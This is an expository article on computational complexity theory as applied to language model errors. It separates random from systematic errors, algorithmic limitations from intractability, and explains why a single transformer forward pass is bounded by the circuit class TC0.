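# Algorithmic Limitations and Intractability as Causes of Systematic Model Errors

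## Systematic errors and the complexity theory behind them

A systematic error of a language model is a wrong answer that the model repeats when asked the same question again, whereas a random error disappears on some repeats. Systematic errors persist either because the model's most probable answer is wrong or because it assigns almost no probability to the right one. The procedure the model learned in training may be too weak for a task that other programs can handle, or no feasible procedure may exist for the task. Distinguishing these causes requires some vocabulary from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them.

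### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier positions into each vector, and a small sub-network transforms every vector separately. From the last vector, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. This whole computation is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

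*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that the forward pass is deterministic, but the resulting text may vary unless the software always takes the most probable token or fixes its random seed. The variation comes from sampling, the step after the forward pass in which the software draws the next token from the probabilities. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs another pass on the result.

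When asked for 17 × 24, a model may answer 408 immediately, or it may first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them. These intermediate tokens form a chain of thought. Each token requires another forward pass, and each pass has the earlier results in its input, so the chain provides both extra computation and a place to store partial results. An error in the chain also stays in the input for every later pass.

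### Success probability and the two kinds of error

For a fixed question x, the success probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, counting every chain of thought that could lead to it. It also depends on the model and the sampling settings. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity to derive the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. If p(x) = 0.1, this chance is about 65% for ten attempts and 99% for 44. If p(x) = 0, it is zero for every k. Picking out the correct attempt requires a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) begins its analysis of repeated attempts by assuming a perfect verifier.

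No finite test can establish that p(x) is exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues note that measurements cannot resolve probabilities below one divided by the number of samples, so "negligible" always means negligible for a given number of samples.

The probability p(x) that a model answers question x correctly does not by itself determine whether its errors are random or systematic. Suppose p(x) = 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread thinly over twenty wrong answers, the right answer is still the most probable one and the errors are random. If the 0.6 falls on a single wrong answer, the error is systematic, even though the model is right 40% of the time.

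Average accuracy does not distinguish systematic errors from random ones. Suppose two models, Even and Split, both score 60% on a set of true-or-false questions. Even has a probability p(x) = 0.6 of answering each question x correctly, while Split is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives formulas that distinguish these cases. The total variance of the marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is the variance of p(x) between questions plus the average variance p(x)(1 − p(x)) between repeated answers to one question.

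| | Even | Split |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) | 0.6 everywhere | 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on 40% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Variance between questions | 0 | 0.24 |
| Variance between repeated answers | 0.24 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Even and Split score about the same when a tester samples one answer per question. Repeating a 100-question test shows the difference, because Even's score varies by about five points from run to run, while Split misses the same 40 questions every time. Majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, would raise Even's score to nearly 100% and leave Split's at 60%.

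Real models lie between Even and Split. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution with p the model's average accuracy, fits the spread of success probabilities well, and that better models have success probabilities near 0 or 1 on more questions. For a model at 60% accuracy, this curve implies a variance of 0.12 between questions and 0.12 between repeated answers, halfway between Even and Split. The balance also shifts with temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation was between repeated answers at temperature 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total was similar.

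*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) used at least 30 samples per question to split model error into a consistent part (squared bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). Its measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, and ranges from 0 (all error is consistent) to 1 (all error is inconsistent). Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

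The ratio depends on how bias is defined. With squared error on the marks, Split scores 0, as it should, but Even scores 0.6 instead of 1, because its average mark of 0.6 falls short of the target and the shortfall counts as bias. Even's most probable answer is right every time, so a decomposition based on the most probable answer would give Even a 1. That version matches the definition of systematic error used here.

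*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated mathematics problems by varying the names and numbers in templates and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures were on problems where the number of water cups was 1. Taking more samples per problem filtered out random errors and made these clusters clearer.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. When a model made an error on one set, it was more likely to make an error on the other, by a factor of 10.7 for a Gemini model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but the ratio alone doesn't establish this. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.6 on a tenth of the questions and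 always answers the others correctly. All its errors are random, because the correct answer is always its most probable one. Yet the chance of a second error is 40% after a first error and 2.5% after a first success, a ratio of 16. Clustered errors show that some questions are harder for the model than others, but finding out whether its most probable answer to a question is wrong requires sampling that question repeatedly.

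### The weights as a program

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its vectors, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions. Every forward pass therefore applies the same operations to its input text, so the weights act as a program and the question as its input. Sampling adds randomness to this program. Chain of thought runs it in a loop that repeatedly replaces the text w with w followed by F(w), the model's next token.

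A model has learned an algorithm for a task when it carries out a procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, including inputs absent from the training data. A model that only stored the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers would pass any test of adding two such numbers, but it would not have learned an algorithm for addition, such as column addition with carrying, which works on numbers of any length.

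Kolaitis and Sengupta idealise transformers as able to process inputs of any length, though real ones have a limit, such as 256,000 tokens. Many of the theorems they survey also let the number of bits in each stored value grow slowly with the length of the input. Strictly, these theorems therefore apply to a family of slightly growing networks rather than to a single network with fixed weights.

### Growth and complexity classes

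Complexity theory measures the resources an algorithm needs, such as time, as a function of the input size n, which may be the number of digits, towns or tokens. For n = 50, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 125,000 steps, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A machine that does a billion steps a second finishes the cubic computation in an eighth of a millisecond and the exponential one in thirteen days. At n = 100, the cubic computation takes a millisecond and the exponential one takes about 40 trillion years.

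Theorists treat an algorithm as feasible if the number of steps it takes grows polynomially with input size n (n², n³, or any fixed power). This convention is rough because it describes what happens as n grows, and it can mislead at any particular size. For example, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but at n = 50 it needs nearly ninety times as many steps as an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ.

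A complexity class is the set of problems that a given kind of machine can solve within a given resource limit. Several of the classes relevant to transformers are defined using circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the time needed when all gates work in parallel.

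| Class | What solves its problems | An everyday problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether a motion has a majority |
| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like the logarithm of n | Following five cups through a list of swaps |
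| P | Algorithms that run in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route between two towns |
| BPP | Polynomial-time algorithms that toss coins and are right with probability at least 2/3 on every input | Testing whether two algebraic formulas always agree, by trying random numbers |
| NP | Polynomial-time verifiers, which check a proposed solution | Completing a Sudoku grid |
| P/poly | Polynomial-size circuits that may differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next | Working from a crib sheet, with a separate sheet for each length of question |

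BPP requires p(x) to be at least 2/3 for every input x, though any constant above one half could replace 2/3. An efficient program with Even's success probabilities therefore meets the condition, while one with Split's does not, even though their averages are equal.

A problem is in NP if its correct solutions are easy to check, which is true of every problem in P. P/poly requires only that small circuits exist, even if nobody can find them. Those circuits may encode the result of an enormous computation, as the weights of a trained model do. For the smaller circuit classes, theorists often add a uniformity condition, under which one simple program must generate the circuit for every input length n. With that condition, AC0 is contained in TC0, TC0 in NC1, and NC1 in P. P is contained in both NP and BPP, and BPP in P/poly. AC0 is known to be strictly smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits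 cannot compute the majority function. Whether TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even than P, remains open.

### Reductions and completeness

A school has to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. It can draw a dot for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a pupil. A timetable exists exactly when three colours are enough to colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This translation is a reduction from timetabling to colouring. A fast algorithm for colouring would give a fast one for timetabling, so if timetabling has no fast algorithm, colouring has none either.

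A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Colouring a graph with three colours is complete for NP, and so is Sudoku on grids of growing size, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would make P equal to NP. The reductions have to be easier than the class itself, because otherwise a reduction could solve the original problem instead of just translating it.

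A problem that recurs in research on transformers is to decide whether a list of rearrangements of five objects, such as the five cups in the table, returns every object to its starting place when carried out in order. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) cites David Barrington's 1986 proof that this problem is NC1-complete. If TC0 circuits could solve it, TC0 would therefore equal NC1.

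### Worst-case and average-case hardness

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for three-colouring maps fails on some maps, but those maps may be rare in practice. Average-case hardness is the stronger property that efficient algorithms fail on a sizeable share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Whether a problem is hard in this sense depends on the distribution. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often easy, since half of all whole numbers are even, but cryptographers rely on the belief that the product of two large random primes is hard to factor.

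Both kinds of hardness are properties of an infinite family of inputs, not of a single question. For any one Sudoku grid, a short program with the solution written into it can print the answer. A hardness theorem therefore applies to a particular benchmark only with further argument about which inputs the benchmark contains.

### Results that rest on a conjecture

Most hardness results have the form "if this conjecture is true, then no efficient algorithm exists". Failure to find an efficient algorithm is by itself weak evidence that none exists. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that primality testing was known to be in NP from the mid-1970s, but three researchers in Kanpur showed that it is in P only in 2002.

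Sometimes only part of a result depends on a conjecture. Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer, trained by gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps), learns an NC1-complete problem with chain of thought. This proof needs no conjecture about complexity classes. Their further claim, that the transformer has thereby learned something beyond TC0, depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

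P versus NP is still open, but OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of an algebraic analogue on 23 November 2026, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports. The analogue is that no small circuits of additions and multiplications compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant with all its minus signs turned to plus. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic states in its documentation that no human mathematician has checked its proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The result would not settle P versus NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that a proof that P differs from NP felt close to him for the first time. Varun Kanade of Oxford, in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thought that such a proof would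 probably still need new approaches.

Conjectures can also turn out to be false. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* describes a claimed AI-made algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the NP-complete problem 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. This is a weak source, a newsletter post written partly by a chatbot. Experts, including the two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are reviewing the claim. If it holds up, results that assume the hypothesis would lose their support. Results that assume only that P differs from NP would be unaffected, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time without running in polynomial time.

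## Defining the two causes of failure

A task is a set of questions together with the correct answers to each. A budget limits time, memory and the length of the output. An algorithm is feasible for a given task and budget if it stays within the budget and answers every question correctly. A randomized algorithm is allowed a small probability of error.

A model's failure at a task is due to an algorithmic limitation if a feasible algorithm for the task exists but the model does not carry one out. The failure is due to intractability if no feasible algorithm exists. Both definitions apply only when the question and the training data together contain enough information to determine the answer.

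Output length matters because a chain of thought gives a language model extra computation. Some answers are also too long for any solver to write within a given output limit. Ten people can queue in 3,628,800 orders, so no algorithm can list them all in 100,000 tokens. A short program that prints the list would be easy to write, but that is a different task. In complexity theory, the time budget is usually any polynomial in the input size.

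### Three kinds of algorithmic limitation

A representation limit is an algorithmic limitation in which no setting of the model's weights computes the function within the permitted output length. More training cannot remove it, though a different architecture or a longer chain of thought might.

A learning limit occurs when suitable weights exist but training does not find them. The training data may contain too few examples, or gradient descent may converge to a shortcut that works only on those examples.

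In an execution error, the model follows roughly the right procedure but small errors accumulate. Suppose a model performs each step of a calculation correctly with probability 0.99 and never corrects a slip. It gets through 100 steps without error 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. At 100 steps, the right answer is probably still the most common one, because the slips lead to many different wrong answers. At 1,000 steps, the right answer is very unlikely to appear in any ordinary number of samples, so the error counts as systematic even though no single wrong answer dominates. If the model performed each step correctly with probability 0.9999, it would complete 1,000 steps without error 90% of the time.

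The boundary between execution errors and learning limits is blurred, since better training might find weights that produce fewer execution errors. However, a model with execution errors typically does well on short inputs and gets gradually worse on longer ones, while a model that has learned a shortcut can fail even on a short input if the shortcut doesn't work on it.

### Missing information, faulty data and unfamiliar inputs

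OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are unanswerable, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason. For example, a model cannot work out a stranger's unpublished birthday.

Faulty training data cause a different problem. A model trained on many statements of a common misconception may repeat it, and in doing so it reproduces its data accurately.

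Unfamiliar inputs are harder to separate from algorithmic limitations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", a question that may be rare in training data and so produce errors. But a model that has learned an algorithm for a task should also answer the task's rare questions. If a model fails on them, the unfamiliar input has exposed a learning limit.

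### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech derived a bound that covers several of these causes. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text from a large corpus but have not been trained further to act as assistants. The bound assumes that the corpus contains no errors.

The derivation turns the base model into a classifier for the question "Is this response valid?". Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong responses. Half of its test set consists of valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half of wrong responses drawn uniformly at random. If err_iiv is the share of this test set that the classifier gets wrong, then the model's own error rate, err, satisfies

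err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted responses up or down.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the classifier's mistakes with the text the model produces. Each wrong response makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set. If the classifier accepts it, the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test set. If the classifier rejects valid responses that make up a share s of the training distribution, they add s/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model gives all rejected responses a total probability within δ of s. Valid responses account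 for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

An example about birthdays shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the correct date, which accounts for half the test examples, so err_iiv is one half. Because the classifier accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

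For facts with no pattern behind them, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, the bound takes a form that one can estimate from the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter for small datasets. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for a hundred million examples but only 8% for a million.

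A model could memorise the facts that occur once, so the errors need not fall on those. The singleton rate estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never occurred in training, using a method due to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses or abstains on the rest, and whose error rate comes close to the lower bound. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing time it uses, and does not depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, so it describes missing information rather than intractability.

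References to books and articles do not fit this explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that publications usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent them. A simple database of titles built from the same data would be more reliable, which suggests that the errors come from an algorithmic limitation and not from missing information.

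The classifier can perform badly because information is missing, the model is too weak or the computation is too hard, and the general bound does not identify which. The bound also does not make errors inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a question-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is not a calibrated model of its training text. Later training can also move a base model towards abstaining, especially if the scoring takes confidence into account.

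### Two kinds of poor model

Kalai and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can be poor. Its family, meaning all the models that differ from it only in their weights, may contain no good model for the task. Or the family may contain a good model, but the model at hand is a bad fit. These correspond to representation limits and learning limits, respectively. They define opt as the lowest share of responses that any of the family's classifiers misclassifies. On multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, every model in the family has an error rate of at least 2(1 − 1/C) · opt.

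Their example is the trigram model, a common kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete two sentences:

- "She lost it and was completely out of ..." (her mind)
- "He lost it and was completely out of ..." (his mind)

In both sentences, the trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her" the same probability a each time, and "his" the same probability b. Its error rate is 1 − a on the sentence about her and 1 − b on the sentence about him. If the two sentences are equally common, the average is 1 − (a + b)/2. Since a + b cannot exceed 1, every trigram model errs at least half the time. The general formula gives the same result with C = 2 and opt = 1/2.

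No amount of training data helps a trigram model here. A model that used the previous eight words could get both sentences right, but this would replace the representation limit with a learning limit, because the model would have far more contexts to learn. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word contexts and 10³² possible eight-word ones.

The letter-counting example is less clear-cut. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. The correct answer is 1, but it answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. At 95% confidence, ten failures are consistent with a success probability of up to about 26%. But V3 gave only two different answers, both wrong, which suggests that its most probable answer is wrong and the error is therefore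 systematic.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out and checking each letter. A feasible algorithm therefore exists, and V3's failure comes from an algorithmic limitation. Kalai and colleagues also consider whether V3 failed because the question was unlike its training data, but they think a poor model is the more likely explanation because R1 succeeds.

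This limitation is harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their analysis, attribute the failure to tokens, since a model receives DEEPSEEK as pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as individual letters. Tokens make the task awkward but not impossible, because a model could store the number of Ds in each token in its weights and add the four counts. That suggests a learning limit. However, V3 had to answer without any working, while R1 wrote a chain of thought, so the models differed in both training and output length. Letting V3 spell out the word first would help to separate these two effects.

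### Applying the definitions to hard cases

| Task | Is there a feasible algorithm? | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a stranger's birthday that appears in no training text | The question does not arise, because the information is missing | Missing information |
| Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK | Yes | Algorithmic limitation |
| Decrypting a message without the key | No, if the cipher is secure | Intractability |
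| Finding the best knapsack when the numbers are very long | No, if P ≠ NP | Intractability |
| Finding a knapsack within 1% of the best | Yes | Algorithmic limitation |
| Testing whether a number is prime | Yes, both before and after 2002 | Algorithmic limitation |

The definitions need the condition about information because of cases like the stranger's birthday. A program that prints "7 March" is short, fast and correct for some strangers. A feasible algorithm therefore exists in a trivial sense, but nothing in the question or the training data gives a reason to choose it. If the prompt includes an obituary that gives the date, a wrong answer is due to an algorithmic limitation.

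Failure to decrypt a message without the key looks similar but usually has a different cause. With a 128-bit key and a long message in English, normally only one key produces readable text, so the encrypted text determines the message, but the solver lacks the time to find it. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Kalai and colleagues show that their bound also applies to such questions, assuming the model cannot break the cipher. If the key is a one-time pad, which is random and as long as the message, the solver lacks information instead, because every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. Anyone who has the key can decrypt quickly, so a model that has it and still fails has an algorithmic limitation.

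In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the solver has to pack the most valuable selection that a bag can carry. A standard method fills in a table with one row per item and one column per unit of capacity. With 100 items, the table has 100,000 entries if the capacity is 1,000, but about 10⁵² if the capacity is a 50-digit number. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. If an answer within 1% of the best is good enough, an algorithm can round the values to keep its table small, and it then takes roughly a hundred million steps for 100 items. A packing 5% below the best may therefore be a failure caused by intractability if the task requires the exact optimum, or by an algorithmic limitation if an answer within 1% is enough.

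If a model had failed at primality testing in 1990, its failure would have been an algorithmic limitation, even though the problem was not proved to be in P until 2002. A feasible deterministic algorithm existed in 1990, although nobody had found it. Fast randomised tests with a tiny chance of error had been available since the 1970s, and they also met the definition of a feasible algorithm.

### Fixed input sizes and undiscovered algorithms

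A critic could object that hardness theorems place no strict limit on any real model, because they concern infinite families of inputs. A real model accepts only finitely many inputs, so a lookup table could store every answer.

Counting the lookup table toward the program's memory limit answers part of this objection. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a table of their sums is small. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many for any device to store their products, so a model that multiplies such numbers correctly must do something other than look up answers. If a program's size includes its table, "no program of this size solves the task in this time" is a meaningful claim about a single input length.

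Such claims are hard to prove, however. Counting arguments show that most functions need enormous circuits, but they rarely show this for a particular function of interest. NP-hardness does not prove such claims either. It cannot explain a failure on a benchmark with 30-item knapsacks, for example, since a computer can check all 2³⁰ selections, about a billion, in minutes at most. The evidence that factoring a 2,048-bit product of two primes is infeasible comes from the running times of the best known algorithms, and it could change if someone found a faster one.

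The other objection is that "intractable" may only mean that nobody has found a fast algorithm yet. But the evidence for hardness varies by problem. Primality testing turned out to be in P, and nobody had ever shown it to be NP-complete. Exact knapsack is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems that researchers have attacked for decades. Their lack of success is evidence that knapsack is hard, but not proof. Anyone who claims that a problem is intractable should therefore name the conjecture the claim relies on, and a problem with neither a known fast algorithm nor a hardness result should count as unclassified.

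Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, takes the doubt further for claims about human-level language. He argues that if P ≠ NP makes it intractable to produce organisms that use language, then their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely event. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept that such an event happened. But evolution may have solved an easy instance of the problem, since it produced these organisms once, under one set of conditions, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can have easy instances. The history of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence about P versus NP, just as solving one Sudoku would be.

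### How arguments about language models confuse the causes

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five categories by the kind of limit alleged. Most of the categories correspond to a cause defined above.

| Category | Claim about human-level language | Corresponding cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No algorithm can produce it, whatever the budget | A stronger claim than intractability |
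| Computational complexity | Algorithms exist, but none is feasible | Intractability |
| Learnability | A feasible algorithm exists, but models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Learning limit or missing information |
| Representation capacity | Language models lack the capacity for it | Representation limit |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computation at all | None |

Execution errors have no category of their own. The learnability category also combines cases where the data do not determine the right function with cases where they do but training fails to find it.

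One example is a prediction the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in 2020. Because one trained model, GPT-2, had given wrong completions of "Three plus five equals", they argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM". GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do simple sums. Guerzhoy classifies the prediction as a claim about learnability, but suspects it came from an intuition about representation, namely that a language model produces digits much as a trigram model would.

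Other arguments fit either category, depending on how one reads them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that human-level language needs symbolic reasoning and that language models cannot do it. Guerzhoy notes that this could mean that current architectures lack the capacity for symbolic reasoning, or that it is intractable for neural networks of any size. A new architecture would answer only the claim about capacity.

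Guerzhoy concludes that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments are really about learnability. He includes Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models, or internal simulations of how the world behaves. He reasons that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so the obstacle must be learning. But the approximation theorems let the network grow as large as the function requires, so they do not show that a transformer of fixed size can compute the function in one forward pass.

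In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a proof that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable. The proof concerns the difficulty of finding a suitable model, not of running it once found, so in the terms used here it would be a learning limit. Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies a gap between the paper's claim and its proof. The original paper's abstract and introduction are about the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but its proof allows any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Assuming standard conjectures, the proof therefore shows that some such distributions are too hard to learn, but leaves open whether human behaviour is one of them.

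## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Requiring an immediate answer is the strictest limit on output length, and it leaves the model only one forward pass. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so problems with many dependent steps are the natural place to look for representation limits.

### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a TC0 circuit can reproduce everything a forward pass does. They assume a fixed number of layers, d, and an input of n tokens. They also assume logarithmic precision, meaning that the vector at each position, like every other intermediate value, fits into c log n bits for some constant c. That is enough to store the number of another position, but not a copy of the whole input. Their construction replaces each part of the pass with a small circuit:

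1. Any function of one, two or three such values becomes a lookup table. One value has 2^(c log n) = n^c possible settings, so three values have n^(3c), which is still polynomial. The circuit has an AND gate for each setting, which outputs 1 on that setting alone. It has an OR gate for each output bit, which collects the AND gates on which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the front, its depth is 3.
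2. The first vector at each position depends only on the token and its position, so a lookup table of depth 3 produces it.
3. In each layer, attention gives every pair of positions a score that depends on their two vectors. Lookup tables of depth 3 compute all these scores in parallel.
4. For each position, attention adds up the n scores. Threshold gates can add n numbers in a constant depth, D.
5. More lookup tables of depth 3 divide each score by the total and multiply the matching vector by the result. A second addition, of depth D, sums these weighted vectors.
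6. A last set of lookup tables, again of depth 3, applies the layer's small sub-network.

Each layer adds 9 + 2D to the depth, so the whole pass has depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d. Neither D nor d depends on n, so the depth stays constant as the input grows, and the size stays polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with very little memory can print the circuit for every n, which satisfies the uniformity condition.

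One pass therefore cannot solve any problem outside TC0 at every input length. If TC0 differs from P, one such problem is Horn satisfiability, which is deciding whether a set of facts, if-then rules and prohibitions is consistent. The same limit applies to a majority vote over many one-pass answers, because the vote adds little more than another threshold gate.

The theorem does not give a length at which a particular model must fail. Suppose each of a model's vectors holds 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits in all. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so c would have to be about 3,300, and a lookup table for a single vector would have n^3,300 rows. That size is polynomial in n, but the bound places no practical restriction on the model. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may solve such problems easily when n is small.

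Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. Transformers train quickly on modern hardware because they process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate, but have not proved, that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Hard attention, constant precision and rounding

Real models use softmax attention, in which every position gets some weight. Theorists also study hard attention, which reads only the position with the highest score. When several positions tie, unique hard attention picks one of them and average hard attention takes their mean. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the upper bounds for a single pass:

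| Attention | Bits per value | One pass stays within |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Unique hard attention doesn't add up n numbers, so its circuit needs no threshold gates. Constant precision has a similar effect because rounding eventually stops sums from growing. With three significant bits, for example, 8 + 1 rounds back to 8, so a counter that adds ones gets stuck at 8. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves the AC0 bound for softmax attention with constant precision, so such a model cannot compute majority or parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd) at every length.

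Li and colleagues point out a gap in the TC0 proof, which assumes that each sum is computed exactly and rounded once at the end. Hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the three-bit format, where (1 + 4) + 5 = 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) = 8. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 bound still holds under step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left open the case of floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision, which is closer to practice.

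Conversely, Li and colleagues showed that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute every function in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with n. No proof can therefore lower the upper bound below TC0 for these models.

### Composing permutations of five objects

In the five-cup problem, cups A to E stand in a row, and the question is whether a list of n rearrangements returns them all to their places. The rearrangement 2 3 1 4 5 puts the cup from place 2 in place 1, the cup from place 3 in place 2 and the cup from place 1 in place 3, and leaves the other two alone. Here is a list of four:

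| Step | Rearrangement | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 2 | 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 3 | 3 1 2 4 5 | D B C E A |
| 4 | 1 2 5 3 4 | D B A C E |

The answer is no, because A, C and D have moved. A short loop can solve a list of rearrangements of any length by storing the current order of the five cups and updating it after each rearrangement. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every possible update.

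The example also shows why the problem is NC1-complete. Step 3 reverses step 1, and step 4 reverses step 2. If steps 1 and 3 did nothing, step 4 would undo step 2 and every cup would return to its starting position. The same would happen if steps 2 and 4 did nothing. The cups end up out of place only when both pairs are active, so the list behaves like an AND gate with one input controlling each pair.

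Barrington's proof builds whole circuits this way. Adding one fixed rearrangement to the end of the list swaps "home" and "out of place", which gives a NOT gate. Replacing each step of the list with another such list, relabelling the places where necessary, connects one gate's output to the next gate's input. Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about 4^(log₂ n) = n² rearrangements. One forward pass therefore cannot solve the cup problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

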